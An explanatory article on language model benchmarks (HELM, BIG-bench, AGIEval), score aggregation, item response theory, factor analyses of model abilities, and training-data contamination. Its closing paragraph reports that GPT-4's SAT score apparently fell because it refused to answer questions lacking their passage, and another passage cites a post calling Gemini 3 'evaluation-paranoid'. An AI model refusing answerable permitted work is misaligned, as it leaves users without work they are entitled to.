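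On seven models not used in its design, Flash-HELM kept ranks within these limits and reduced computation by a factor of up to 200. The reduction is much smaller for strong models because they need the larger samples. HELM's developers later added the procedure to their software.

### Estimating ability with item response theory

Average scores are comparable only if the models answered the same questions or equally hard ones. Item response theory addresses this by estimating a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, applied it to 22 datasets from five HELM leaderboards, with answers from 172 models. They used its simplest version, the Rasch model:

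Chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 12% if it is two units lower. Suppose model X gets 73% right on questions of difficulty 0, and model Y gets 50% right on questions of difficulty 2. X has the higher score, but the formula gives X an ability of 1 and Y an ability of 2.

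The researchers estimate each question's difficulty from a table of which models answered which questions correctly. Software looks for the difficulties that make this pattern of answers most probable. The researchers can then estimate a new model's ability from its answers to just a small selection of questions.

Rasch scoring adds little to the ranking when all the models answer the same questions. Stanford CRFM reports that on CivilComments, Rasch abilities ranked the models in the same order as their average scores. Rasch scoring is more useful when the questions differ. Truong and colleagues drew easy and hard sets of 100 questions from each dataset and used each set to score a model. The Rasch estimates were consistent with the model's ability on the full dataset, while the average scores were often far off.

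Another of their comparisons is less informative. They estimated a language model's ability from 50 questions and predicted which of 50 others it would answer correctly. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a question the model got right had been given a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. Predictions from the Rasch model had an AUC of 0.78, while those from the average score had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. But predictions from an average give every question the same probability, so their AUC had to be 0.50.

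#### Predicting difficulty from the text

Measuring the difficulty of each new question normally requires answers from many models. Truong and colleagues instead trained a program to predict difficulty from the question's text. A language model first turns the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a simple formula converts these into a difficulty. They call this amortised calibration, because the work of training the program is spread over all future questions. The predicted difficulties worked about as well as the measured ones.

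Knowing how difficult each question is also allows adaptive testing, in which software chooses each question based on the model's answers so far. If p is the estimated chance that the model will answer a question correctly, the question's information value is p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and only 0.09 when p is 0.9, so the software chooses questions that the model has about an even chance of getting right.

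Adaptive testing needed 53% fewer questions on average than random selection to reach the same reliability, and up to 86% fewer. On AIR-Bench, a safety test, 31 questions were enough. These figures come from 200 simulated test-takers with randomly drawn abilities, and real models' answers may not follow the Rasch formula as closely. Stanford CRFM also tested a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on CivilComments and found that adaptive testing estimated its ability more accurately than random selection over the first 200 questions. HELM's software now includes the method and precomputed question difficulties for the 22 datasets.

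Adaptive testing works best with a large supply of questions at every level of difficulty, so Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. They used it to create new AIR-Bench questions and compared models' abilities on these with those on the originals. The correlation was an encouraging 0.81 for models that had played no part in setting the difficulties, though there were only eight of them.

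Item response theory can also connect separate leaderboards. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines MMLU results for 6,544 model entries from HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard, of which only 22 appear in both. This puts models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which only HELM had tested, on the same scale as thousands of open models. But the two leaderboards tested models differently, which may violate one of the study's assumptions, according to the paper. Item response theory corrects for harder questions, but not for a prompt or scoring method that suits some models better than others.

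### HELM's switch to average scores

Stanford CRFM's newer leaderboards have replaced the mean win rate with the mean score. HELM Long Context, published in September 2025 to test models on very long texts, ranks them by their mean score on five tests, and HELM Arabic does the same with seven. The change was probably made because of the weakness that Perlitz and colleagues found. A model's mean score, unlike its win rate, stays the same when other models join or leave. The mean score is also easier to interpret, because a win rate of 0.7 doesn't show whether a model answers most questions correctly or only beats weak competitors.

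The change affects the order of real models. Stanford CRFM published each model's five scores on HELM Long Context, which makes it possible to calculate the old measure as well:

| Model | Mean score | Rank by mean score | Mean win rate | Rank by win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 2 | 0.64 | 4, tied |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 3 | 0.68 | 3 |
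| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 4 | 0.64 | 4, tied |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 5 | 0.70 | 2 |

GPT-4.1 ranks first under both rules, but Llama 4 Maverick moves from fifth to second. The mean scores of the models in second through fifth place span only 0.011, and each test had just 100 questions, so neither rule's ordering of these four models is very reliable.

The mean score also brings back the problem of different scales. One of the five tests asks for a summary of a novel and uses a version of ROUGE, on which the 11 models scored between 0.110 and 0.176. The gap between the best and worst summaries therefore changes the mean by only 0.013. On a test that requires combining facts from several documents, scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.70, which changes the mean by 0.07. The summary test makes up a fifth of the mean but has very little influence on the ranking.

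### An average that punishes weak results

BIG-Bench Extra Hard uses the harmonic mean:

Harmonic mean = number of tests / sum of (1 / score on each test)

The harmonic mean of 80 and 20 is 2 / (1/80 + 1/20) = 32, while their plain average is 50. A model that scores 50 on both tests gets 50 by either method, so the harmonic mean favours models without serious weaknesses. Raising the 20 to 30 would increase the harmonic mean from 32 to about 44, but raising the 80 to 90 would add less than one point.

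In the example with A, B and C, the harmonic mean widens B's lead over A from 2 points to more than 8 (65.6 to 57.1) because A has two scores of 40. The harmonic mean is useful if one bad failure can make a model unsuitable. But it gives the lowest scores the most influence, and a low score may reflect a badly designed test or a formatting problem. A single zero makes the result zero unless the tester first adds a small amount to every score.

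### One number or a full profile

Combining all the qualities HELM measures into a single number would require deciding how much each one matters, which depends on the user. Perlitz and colleagues also recommend keeping scores for different skills separate where possible, because combining them makes results less reliable.

Some evidence suggests that a single number captures much of a model's performance across datasets. When Truong and colleagues gave each model a single ability for all 22 datasets, they predicted hidden answers with an AUC of 0.83. Giving each model a separate ability for every dataset raised this only to 0.87. However, much of the predictive power came from knowing which questions were hard, so the small gain doesn't show that models have the same strengths.

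A single number also captures less of the variation on individual tasks than on whole benchmarks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analyses tests of AI agents and calculates the weighted combination of scores that best accounts for the differences between systems. This combination explains 67.1% of the variation in scores on whole benchmarks, but only 32.0% on individual tasks. Part of this gap is expected, because averaging many tasks into a benchmark score cancels out random variation. Still, a system's overall rank is a poor guide to whether it can do a particular task.

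Publishing only separate scores also has problems. Few people will read all of HELM's results for a model, and anyone choosing between models still has to decide how much each result matters. Readers may focus on whichever result supports their view, and journalists or developers may calculate their own average without explaining how. Individual scores are also less precise than an average over many tests.

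The most useful approach is to publish the profile with a simple average and to treat models within the margin of error as tied. A plain or normalised average works better here than a win rate, because it doesn't depend on which other models are compared and readers can recalculate it with their own weights. In the five-test example, B leads by two points overall, but a company that needs only the skills in tests 1 to 3 should still choose A, which scores ten points higher on each of them.

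## What the three suites add to one another

HELM, BIG-bench and AGIEval all test knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but otherwise have much less in common. The table compares the original versions from 2022 and 2023.

| | HELM | BIG-bench | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts, academic subjects, web searches | Scattered topics, from Hindu mythology to cryobiology | School subjects and Chinese law |
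| Reasoning | 13 targeted scenarios | Many puzzles, such as logic grids | LSAT and civil service logic |
| Mathematics | School and competition problems | Arithmetic and other contributed tasks | Five exam tasks in two languages |
| Varieties of English | African American English and the English of several countries | Not systematically | No |
| Chinese | No | No Chinese exams, but tasks in other languages, such as Persian | 11 of 20 tasks |
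| Social bias | Stereotypes and unequal mentions of groups | Several tasks | No |
| Toxicity | Writing toxic text and recognising it | No common measure | No |
| Calibration | 14 core scenarios | Compared across model sizes | No |
| Cost | Response time, energy and emissions | No | No |
| Unusual tasks | A few, such as rules about imaginary cows | Many, such as films in emojis | No |
| Comparison with people | Very little | Average and best raters | Average and top exam-takers |
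| Conversation | Questions taken from dialogues | Short exchanges run by a program | No |
| Long tasks with software tools | No | No | No |

Only HELM measures how efficiently a model runs or how often it writes toxic text, and only AGIEval has a large Chinese part. None of the suites includes tasks that take hours or that let the model use a browser and files. They barely test conversation either, since even BIG-bench's games follow a program's script. High scores on all three are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would work as an agent or talk with a person for an hour.

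### A plan, an open call and existing exams

Many of these gaps come from how each team gathered its tests. HELM's team worked from a plan, BIG-bench's invited contributions, and AGIEval's used existing exams.

HELM's plan shows some of what the suite leaves out, but the plan includes only what its designers thought of. BIG-bench adds tasks that few planners would have listed, such as naming a film from a row of emojis.

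An open call brings in such ideas because hundreds of people each know of something odd that a model might get wrong. But nobody is responsible for balancing the tasks, so a subject can be missing because no contributor cared about it.

Institutions already rely on exam scores, but exams are designed to separate candidates, so they leave out anything nearly every candidate can do. Almost anyone who sits the LSAT can follow a simple story or recognise an insult, so the exam doesn't test either. A language model might fail at both and still do well on the exam.

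### Tests that the suites share

Some material appears in more than one suite. HELM and BIG-bench both include BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and a task in which models close sequences of brackets. HELM and AGIEval both include questions from the LSAT and from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. MATH supplies 1,000 of AGIEval's 1,943 mathematics questions but counts as only one of its five mathematics tasks.

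If two suites give a model similar mathematics scores, part of the similarity may come from questions they share. But tests with the same name don't necessarily produce comparable scores. BIG-bench's two versions of BBQ, for example, gave conflicting results.

### Mathematics in each suite

HELM compares models under the same conditions. In its 2022 tests, OpenAI's programming model code-davinci-002 solved 52.1% of the school math problems in GSM8K, text-davinci-002 solved 35.0%, and no other model solved more than 16%.

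Liang and colleagues found that models built for programming also did better on reasoning puzzles written in ordinary English. On one such test, code-davinci-002 scored 72.7% and text-davinci-002 65.1%, while the next best text model, Meta's OPT, scored 29.4%. This suggests that training on code helps with reasoning, but the models also differed in other ways. HELM gives no human scores, so a reader can't tell how the models compare with people.

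BIG-bench shows how mathematical ability changes with model size. On its arithmetic task, for example, GPT-3 and LaMDA improved suddenly once they were large enough. Finding such a pattern requires testing many sizes of the same model, which HELM and AGIEval were not designed to do. However, BIG-bench's result concerns sums with two or three digits, so it is a weak basis for predicting results on competition problems.

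AGIEval compares models' scores with those of human test-takers and across exams. GPT-4 matched the top test-takers on SAT mathematics, but on the Gaokao's mathematics it scored 50.7% on multiple-choice questions, well below the average student, and 15.3% on fill-in questions. Guessing explains part of the gap between the two formats. With four options, a model that knew the answers to about 34% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 50.7%, but 34% is still more than twice GPT-4's fill-in score.

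The contrast between the SAT and the Gaokao could come from the language or from the difficulty of the questions. Human averages can't be used to tell which, because different students sit the two exams and prepare for them differently. The civil service logic questions are a better check because AGIEval has them in both languages. Zhong and colleagues report almost equal scores for GPT-4 on the two versions, so the harder mathematics is probably the main reason for the contrast.

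AGIEval's Gaokao results showed that GPT-4 had not mastered school mathematics in 2023, though a reader who saw only the suite's SAT result might have concluded that it had. The reader would have needed simple sums like those in BIG-bench to find out whether an error came from weak arithmetic, and a suite like HELM to see how a cheaper model compared.

### How many abilities the scores reflect

The three suites contain 266 tests by their own counts, but they may measure far fewer abilities. Results on BIG-bench suggested this, since scores on a few well-chosen subtasks could predict most of the other scores.

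Factor analysis is a statistical method that asks how few underlying abilities could explain many correlated scores. Each supposed ability is called a factor, and a test's loading shows how strongly its scores depend on that factor. If a single factor explains everything that two tests have in common, then:

Correlation between two tests = loading of one test × loading of the other

Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. The factor explains a share of the variation in each test's scores equal to the square of the test's loading, which is 81% for the first test and 64% for the second. The method finds patterns in scores, and researchers then name them.

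#### Three factors in HELM

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed HELM's results for 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so models that did well on one task tended to do well on others. Three factors explained 82% of the variation:

- **Comprehension** covered tasks such as answering questions about a passage and summarising news.
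- **Reasoning** covered mathematics and abstract puzzles, along with BBQ and TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions.
- **Language modelling** covered predicting ordinary text.

Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on the factor for predicting text (−0.50). The lower prediction scores make sense, because this training moves a model away from simply continuing a text.

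Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the three factors fit the data rather poorly. The three-factor solution scored 0.70 on a common measure of fit, while researchers usually look for at least 0.95. A second, Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, gave nearly the same three groups. But it used the same 29 models, so it could not correct for anything unusual about them.

The reasoning factor largely separates two closely related OpenAI models from all the others. Text-davinci-003 scored 3.58 on it and text-davinci-002 scored 3.11, while the next model scored 1.04 and most scored below zero. The two models account for about 78% of the variation in reasoning scores, measured by squared distance from the average.

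This may explain why GSM8K and BBQ had a correlation of 0.97, although GSM8K consists of school mathematics and BBQ of questions about social groups. Burnell and colleagues suggest that BBQ rewards reasoning more than stored knowledge. But text-davinci-002 also scored far above the other text models on both tests, and one or two such outliers can produce a high correlation between tests that otherwise have little in common.

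The language modelling factor may partly reflect how HELM scores the language modelling tasks. It scores them all using the probabilities a model gives to text, whereas it scores most other tasks by checking the model's answers. Liang and colleagues point out that some models had trained on The Pile, a text collection that is one of the language modelling tasks. A high score could therefore come from familiarity with similar text.

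#### One general factor on a public leaderboard

A much larger study, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023; final version 2024), found a single dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard. Many were near copies, so they removed models with similar scores or names until 591 remained.

Language models' scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people on intelligence tests. A general factor explained 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in people. A smaller factor reflected knowledge and reading.

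The researchers had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, including reasoning and mathematics. That model failed because it gave negative values for quantities that cannot be negative. They then tried several alternatives and adjusted the final model to fit the data, so the general factor is better supported than the exact structure around it.

The 12 tests are also less varied than they look, since nine come from MMLU. The other three are GSM8K, HellaSwag and Winogrande, a test of working out who or what a sentence refers to. The three composites of MMLU knowledge questions, on subjects such as ethics and health, correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. But the lowest correlation in the study, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics test. Chance differences between such short tests lower the correlation, but going by the study's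 reliability figures, it could still have reached about 0.80. A test's subject is therefore an imperfect guide to which ability it measures.

Ilić and Gignac prefer to call the general factor "artificial general ability" instead of general intelligence, partly because models may be repeating what they learned rather than solving new problems. None of the tests measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, which are standard parts of human intelligence tests.

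#### Principal components and training

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used a related method, principal component analysis. This method combines test scores into weighted sums, with the weights chosen so that the first sum captures as much of the variation in the scores as possible, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

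A study of 77 base models from 21 families compared their scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and a programming test. The first principal component, roughly an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together the three explained about 97%, far above the minimum of 37.5% that three components would explain in eight equally variable tests, even if the tests were unrelated.

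Ruan and colleagues then compared the components with the amount of computation used in training. Within each family of models, they found an almost straight line:

Capability = family's efficiency × log(training computation) + constant

Model families differed in how much capability they got from the same amount of computation. The general component therefore plausibly reflects how much effective training a model has had, since such training could improve many separate abilities at once.

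Ruan and colleagues also used the components to predict GPT-4's results on tests of agents from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5. They found that some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed a smooth curve when plotted against the components. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, these predictions were more accurate than those based on computation or parameter count.

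Reducing scores to a few components still discards information. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) compares Ruan and colleagues' approach with BenchPress, a method that predicts a model's missing scores from all its known ones. The paper suggests that BenchPress has an advantage because it also uses results outside the fixed set of benchmarks used to derive the components.

The shares of variation in these studies cannot be ranked, because each depends on the tests and models chosen. Ruan and colleagues cite 85% for a single factor from Ilić's earlier work, while the final version of Ilić and Gignac's study reports 66%. *ADELE technical blog* treats the disagreement over whether there are one or three factors as a sign that this research does not yet meet the method's requirements, including a sufficiently varied set of tests.

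### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI has turned the general pattern into a practical scale. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which can compare an old model with a new one even if no single benchmark suits both. The formula resembles the Rasch model's, but each benchmark has a slope as well as a difficulty:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

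If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 73%. With a slope of 0.3, the model at 160 should score 95%. Scores on a steep benchmark therefore approach 100% after a small gain in capability, while a shallow benchmark can separate models over a wider range.

The scale has no natural units or maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The software estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models tested on it. A specialised model can have a low index value even if it excels in its own field.

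Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index to see what a single number leaves out. The first component captures about half the variation, and every benchmark contributes to it positively. The analysis fills in missing scores with those of similar models, which could make models look more alike than they are and so exaggerate this share.

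The second component is only borderline significant, but its pattern is recognisable. Models that score high on it do well on tests of computer use and office work, and relatively badly on vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, hence the joking name "Claudiness".

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component. One deep ability may improve everything, or developers may improve many unrelated abilities together because customers want them all. Both would produce similar benchmark scores. The second component is modest evidence for many unrelated abilities, because Anthropic worked hard on agents and programming and its models did not become equally exceptional at advanced mathematics.

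A better test would be a benchmark for an unusual skill that developers had not trained for. If general capability still predicted the results, that would support the idea of a single deep ability. However, outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't easily identify such a skill.

### What happens among models of similar strength

High correlations between tests do not prove that the tests measure one ability. Children's height and vocabulary both increase between the ages of three and fifteen, although neither causes the other. Similarly, increasing a model's size can raise its scores on tests of different abilities.

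Suppose that scores on two tests each depend on model size and on a skill specific to that test, and that the two skills are unrelated. If size contributes 4 units of variance to each score and the specific skill contributes 1, the correlation between the tests is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Among models closer in size, where size contributes only 0.25 units, the correlation falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2, and among models of the same size it is zero.

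Epoch AI warns that the range of models tested affects the correlations between benchmarks in its own data, where the median rank correlation is 0.73. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings have more room to differ from those of other benchmarks. The same caution applies to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which reports strong positive correlations across 14 benchmarks for 39 models from 2019 to 2025.

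Burnell and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on HELM. They report how strongly each factor is related to the logarithm of model size, with correlations of 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling. A standard formula estimates how much two factors would still have in common among models of equal size. For comprehension and reasoning, it gives:

(0.51 − 0.70 × 0.51) / √((1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.51²)) ≈ 0.25

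| Pair of factors | Correlation | Correlation after allowing for size |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Reasoning and language modelling | 0.22 | −0.04 |

With only 29 models, each adjusted figure has a margin of error of about ±0.4, so none is clearly different from zero. Much of what HELM's three factors share may therefore come from model size.

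In the leaderboard data, by contrast, Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of only 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters. If size affected the tests only through that factor, controlling for size would lower the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to about 0.67, so the number of parameters alone doesn't explain the general factor. But the number of parameters is an incomplete measure of training, because a small model trained on a lot of good text can score higher than a larger one. Nobody had enough information about the 591 models to also control for the amount and quality of their training data.

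Models of similar overall strength can differ widely on a single task. In HELM's 2022 results, a model from Anthropic and one from Microsoft had similar accuracy on most scenarios but differed by 12 points in completing facts. Even a clear leader can do badly on one task. Text-davinci-002 was consistently accurate on most of RAFT's classification tasks but scored 40.8% on deciding which studies belong in a research review, where several weaker models scored 97.5%. The weaker models' identical scores may mean that they gave the more common answer every time, but text-davinci-002 still did worse than that strategy would have.

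A general score is most informative when models are far apart. A buyer can use it to see that a 2026 model will beat one from 2022 at nearly everything. When two models have almost the same general score, their differences on individual tasks matter more, and only separate tests can show them.

### Rating what each question demands

Another problem with factor analysis is that the factors can change whenever someone adds new models or tests. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this by starting with the questions instead of the models' scores.

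They wrote descriptions of 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five are fields of knowledge. The last two are how unusual a question is and how much time it takes. GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to 5 on every scale, and each step up should mean that roughly a tenth as many people could answer. Five of the researchers checked these ratings by rating samples of questions themselves. Their agreed ratings matched GPT-4o's closely, averaging 0.86 on an agreement index where 0.7 is usually considered good.

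The researchers then tested 15 models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions where no other demand is higher. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the hardest questions many times would bring that percentage below 40%, but the ability estimate would stay at 4.3 because the model would do no worse at any given level.

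Of the 16,108 questions, 1,931 (about 12%) come from AGIEval. They cover seven English tasks: the three LSAT sections, the two SAT subjects, the combined GRE and GMAT mathematics, and the translated civil service questions. The set includes none of AGIEval's Chinese tasks.

The ratings showed that some of these exams measure more than their labels suggest. The civil service questions are meant to test logical reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that they also place considerable demands on most of the other abilities, so a wrong answer could come from something other than bad logic. The GRE and GMAT questions rated low on every demand scale, so they may be too easy to reveal much about strong models. Across all 20 benchmarks, few questions required spatial reasoning or an understanding of other minds.

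The models' profiles give a reason to doubt that one ability explains all their scores. Knowledge depended mainly on model size. Logical and quantitative reasoning improved most in models trained to reason at length, including some small ones. Two models could therefore have similar averages even if one was stronger in knowledge and the other in reasoning.

The ratings also helped to predict which individual questions a model would answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor on each model's results and measured success by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. The predictors averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks. A fine-tuned language model that read the questions directly did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on unfamiliar ones.

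This doesn't show that models have 18 separate abilities, because the researchers chose the scales and some of them overlap. Abstraction, for example, correlated above 0.8 with two other scales. Part of the predictive power also comes from features such as how long a question takes and how easy its answer is to guess. The method is most useful for describing what a test requires and where a model tends to fail.

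### Whether harms and calibration follow general ability

Most of these studies analyse only how well models perform tasks, so we can infer little about harm from a general factor in their results. Burnell and colleagues included BBQ but treated it as a reasoning task, which suggests they used its accuracy score rather than its bias score. The choice of score matters because the models that were most accurate on BBQ in HELM also gave the most stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions.

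Recognising harmful text is likewise different from producing it. CivilComments, which tests whether a model can spot toxic comments, had a loading of 0.83 on the reasoning factor in Burnell and colleagues' study. Even the link between reasoning and spotting toxic comments was not reliable, since OPT was one of HELM's more accurate models overall but did no better than chance on CivilComments.

Some risks did increase with ability. Liang and colleagues found that more accurate models reproduced more copyrighted text word for word, with text-davinci-002, Anthropic's model, and the largest original GPT-3 model copying the most. The largest models were good at writing realistic headlines for a given claim, which could help someone spread disinformation. Toxicity on the core scenarios showed no such trend.

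It is harder to tell whether calibration depends on the same factor as accuracy, because calibration improved with model size on BIG-bench but had no consistent link with accuracy on HELM. Zhou and colleagues' scale for knowing what one knows rates how much a question requires this skill, but doesn't compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. To find out whether they share a factor, researchers would have to include calibration and accuracy in one analysis, using models of similar strength.

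## Leaked questions, outgrown tests and their replacements

A benchmark's questions stay the same while models and their training data change, so its scores get harder to interpret. Questions leak into the training data, and even without leaks, models eventually answer nearly all of them correctly.

### How questions reach the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers collect much of that data from the web, which contains test files, exam solutions and discussions of particular questions. A model that has seen a question with its answer may answer correctly from memory.

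Brown and colleagues tried to filter benchmark questions out of GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in. They then removed every suspicious question from each benchmark and tested the model on the rest. Most scores hardly changed, so they concluded that either their method flagged too much or contamination had little effect. Some flagged overlaps gave the model no useful information, such as "kayak = kayak" in a task about reversed words. But GPT-3 had seen 132 questions from a test of pronouns. Five tests of text prediction were almost entirely in its training data, so the team withheld their results.

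New questions can expose a leak that a filter missed. OpenAI tested GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. As *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* recounts, Horace He found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. If the old and new problems were equally hard, the chance of all ten correct answers falling among the old ones would be about 1 in 185,000.

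Contamination can also happen by accident and stay hidden. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that its model was trained on material derived from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. GPQA has no training questions, but the site that hosts it labels the whole test "train" by default, and the developers' software selected data by label. Because the material was paraphrased and heavily diluted, the model's GPQA score rose slowly, as it would have if the model had been learning science. Outsiders found the problem when they inspected the data.

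The developers now check each dataset against a list based on its original publication, which would have prevented this leak. They also search their training data for word sequences that match test questions, but this can miss paraphrases. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines these paraphrases, including whether training on copies of some questions helps a model answer others from the same benchmark. If it does, removing only the leaked questions from a test doesn't fully correct the score.

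Outsiders can seldom check whether a model's training data included test questions. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 models and found that the developers of only nine had released the training data or reported how much it overlapped with test data.

### BIG-bench's canary string

BIG-bench's organisers tried to prevent contamination by placing a unique code, called a canary string, in the task files. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete every document that contains it. Researchers can also test whether a trained model can reproduce the code. Because it is a long random sequence of letters and digits, a model that can write it out without searching the web was almost certainly trained on text containing it.

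*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as models that can reproduce the canary string. Filtering by the string therefore failed, at least in part, at three leading developers.

It is harder to tell whether these models also saw the test questions, but other evidence shows that GPT-4's training data included them. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023) disclosed that parts of BIG-bench had been included by accident, and OpenAI left the benchmark out of its results. According to jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a summary of tests by others, the raw version of GPT-4 also reproduced large portions of code for four of 19 tasks. One was simple arithmetic, where remembering the code that generates the questions is less useful than remembering the answers would be.

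The BIG-bench canary string is the only evidence that Gemini 3 Pro trained on BIG-bench questions. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers from it that Google probably trained on a broad range of benchmarks. But the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation, and other benchmarks include it in their own canary strings, so a model could learn it without training on any BIG-bench questions.

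Google removes documents that contain the text of benchmark questions rather than filtering by canary string. A commenter on *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* with direct knowledge of Gemini defends this as the stronger method because it also catches copies without the string. The post's author objects that it misses benchmarks nobody at Google thought to list. Each method catches documents the other misses, and the commenter would prefer to use both.

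A model that fails to produce the string may still have been trained on the questions. Someone may have copied them to another site without the string, or the model may have seen the string too rarely to memorise it.

### Leaks in HELM and AGIEval

Most of HELM's datasets were public long before the suite existed, so adding a canary string would have been too late. "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" lists the known cases of contamination, but the list depends on what developers disclosed.

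Later reports added many more cases. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), a community record of such cases, lists five datasets from HELM's core scenarios as contaminated for GPT-3.5: IMDB, MMLU, XSUM, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. An entry doesn't mean the model saw every question or that its score rose.

AGIEval is more exposed because it consists largely of published exams, whose questions and answers students and teachers discuss online. Achiam and colleagues searched GPT-4's training data for the exam papers OpenAI tested it on, and found overlaps with 39% of the LSAT questions and 12% of the SAT reading and writing questions. These papers were different from AGIEval's, so the figures are only a rough guide to its contamination. A match also doesn't prove that the model saw an answer, since the matching text may be a reading passage from a published book.

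The datasets that AGIEval reuses add other risks:

- **The lawyer exam questions** come from the training set of JEC-QA. A developer who followed the usual rules, and trained only on training sets, could have trained on AGIEval's test.
- **The competition problems** come from MATH. OpenAI included part of MATH's training set in GPT-4's data, as *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) notes, so GPT-4 had practised on problems of the same kind.
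- **The GRE and GMAT problems** come from AQuA-RAT. *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs* (2024) estimates that GPT-4 had seen 34% of a sample of these and OpenAI's davinci-002 had seen 90%.

The 34% figure is based on only 50 questions, so its margin of error is about 13 points. The statistical method used infers contamination from a model's behaviour rather than by searching the training data.

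### The SAT reading test without its passages

Zhong and colleagues also ran the SAT English test with the reading passages removed, and all three OpenAI models did much better than expected. The test has 206 questions with four options each, so guessing earns about 25%. These are the scores in per cent:

| Prompt | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, answer only | 38.4 | 44.2 | 51.0 | 88.8 |
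| No examples, chain-of-thought | 44.2 | 45.6 | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| Solved examples, answer only | 48.1 | 53.9 | 63.6 | 88.8 |
| Solved examples, chain-of-thought | 48.5 | 51.5 | 62.6 | 85.9 |

Zhong and colleagues list this run in their results but don't discuss it, so it's unclear how GPT-4 correctly answered up to 64% of questions about texts it had not been given, or why its score fell to 25.2% when it had to reason first without examples.

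One possible reason for the high scores is memory. The questions come from official practice tests that anyone could download, so GPT-4 may have seen the passages or the answers. To reach 63.6% by memory and blind guessing alone, it would have needed to remember the answers to about half the questions:

(63.6 − 25) / (100 − 25) ≈ 0.51

That is far more than the 12% overlap OpenAI found on its own SAT paper. A model that had the answers to 12% of the questions and guessed the rest would score only 34%.

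The questions and their options may also give answers away. A question about an author's main purpose can reveal the topic, some wrong options are too extreme to be plausible, and several questions about one passage provide clues to one another. Even text-davinci-003, the weakest of the three models, scored well above chance. That result fits this explanation but doesn't rule out memorization, because OpenAI probably trained all three models on similar web text.

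Neither explanation accounts for the drop to 25.2%, because asking GPT-4 to reason would not erase its memory or change the options. The most likely cause is refusal, since a response that begins by stating that the passage is missing may end without choosing an option. Achiam and colleagues report the same behaviour on exam questions that came without their graph.

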